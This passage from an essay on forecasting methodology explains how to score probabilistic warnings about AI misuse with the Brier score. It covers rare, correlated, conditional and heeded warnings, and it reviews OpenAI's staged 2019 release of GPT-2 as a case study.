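When events are rare, the Brier score penalizes an issuer only slightly for always saying 0%. If the true chance is 10%, an issuer who says 10% expects a score of 0.09, while one who always says 0% expects 0.10. After ten warnings with no event, the second issuer has a perfect score of 0 and the first has 0.01. An event on the eleventh warning reverses the ranking, raising the averages to 0.091 for the issuer who said 0% and 0.083 for the one who said 10%.

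A short record is therefore weak evidence of whether the stated probabilities were accurate. Ten independent warnings with a true probability of 10% all pass without an event 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so critics who call the issuer alarmist after such a record may be seeing ordinary luck. Two or more events among the ten would also be unremarkable, with a 26% chance. Thirty such warnings all pass without an event only about 4% of the time, so that record would be fair evidence that the stated probabilities were too high.

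Warnings about AI are often not independent. Suppose thirty warnings depend on the same harness, which has a 10% chance of appearing and making them all come true. There is then a 90% chance that none of them will. The scorer should count them as closer to one warning than to thirty.

An issuer that publishes four independent warnings a year would need more than seven years to reach thirty. It can learn faster by also scoring forecasts that resolve sooner, such as whether any public harness will pass the 97% test by June or whether the outside evaluator will see at least 29 successes. Developers could also pool their records if they define events the same way.

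The issuer must settle those definitions before issuing the warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers write down their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result. For Model M, the issuer should likewise decide in advance how many real companies criminals must break into, who will confirm that they used Model M, and what happens if the evidence emerges after the window closes. A break-in on 5 September wouldn't count as an event for a window ending on 31 August, but the record should mention it.

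The Brier score also leaves out events that nobody warned about. Lim and colleagues report that US forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, so forecasters know how many they miss. To count their own misses, AI issuers would need a list of serious incidents, including those involving models that nobody had warned about. Without one, an issuer could keep an excellent score by warning only about the easy cases.

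### Conditional warnings and warnings that people heed

Model M's warning combines a 22% chance that a suitable harness arrives within six months with a 40% chance that the break-in works if it does. The issuer should score the 40% only if the harness arrives. Otherwise nobody has tested whether the break-in works, so the absence of a break-in shouldn't count in favor of a low estimate or against a high one.

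| What happens | Score for 22% (harness arrives) | Score for 40% (works if it arrives) | Score for 9% (capability appears) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 0.05 | No score | 0.01 |
| Harness arrives, break-in fails | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Harness arrives, break-in works | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the overall forecast looks excellent even though the harness surprised the testers. Separate scores reveal this, and would lead them to raise r before the next warning. The issuer also has to give the 40% its own period, such as three months from the harness's arrival. If the harness arrives on 30 August, one day is too short to tell whether the break-in works. If the harness may exist in secret, the issuer can't be sure that the condition was never met and should mark the 40% as unresolved.

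A warning that people act on is harder to score because it may prevent the event it describes. If defenders repair their networks and no break-in follows, the original probability may have been too high, or the repairs may have worked. The issuer could always credit the repairs. To make that claim testable, the issuer should publish two probabilities for the event, one assuming nobody responds and one allowing for the expected response. Only the second can receive an ordinary Brier score, because people are expected to respond.

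The issuer also needs a record of which precautions people took, and when. Suppose a harness appears and attackers try it on 1,000 companies. Of the 600 that made the repairs, three suffer break-ins, compared with 20 of the 400 that didn't. If the first group had been broken into at the same 5% rate as the second, it would have had 30 break-ins, so the repairs may have prevented about 27. That estimate is probably too high, since companies that act on warnings tend to have better security anyway. But if neither group suffers a break-in and the logs contain no blocked attempts, the issuer has no evidence that its warning prevented anything.

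### OpenAI's GPT-2 warning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the full version because it worried that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It released a much smaller version and promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger.

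OpenAI kept its promise and loosened the restriction in stages, releasing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

One of OpenAI's claims can be checked fairly well. In February, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers were able to reproduce its results and publish them. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own version of the full model. The claim was correct, but it can't receive a Brier score because OpenAI gave no probability or date.

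OpenAI's claim that GPT-2 could write convincing text was about an ability, so it could be tested before anyone misused the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its articles. The full model's articles averaged 6.91 out of 10, and those from the version half its size averaged 6.72. These ratings support OpenAI's claim, but they also suggest that withholding the full model prevented little once the half-size version came out in August.

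The central fear, that people would misuse the model on a harmful scale, can't be scored. A warning that something "could" happen is compatible with any outcome, and OpenAI didn't say how much misuse would count or by when. The lack of reported misuse up to November doesn't prove much either. The warning was about access to the full model, but the public had only smaller versions until the Brown copy came out in August. Misuse would also have been hard to detect, because few people were checking whether spam or fake reviews came from a language model. If withholding the model did deter anyone, that left no evidence either.

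The warning was about GPT-2, so later misuse of much stronger models doesn't make it correct. OpenAI could have made it scorable by adding a sentence like this invented one: "There is a 10% chance that, within a year of the full model's release, outside investigators will document a campaign that used it to publish at least 10,000 deceptive articles or posts." That forecast would score 0.01 if no such campaign was documented in that time and 0.81 if one was.
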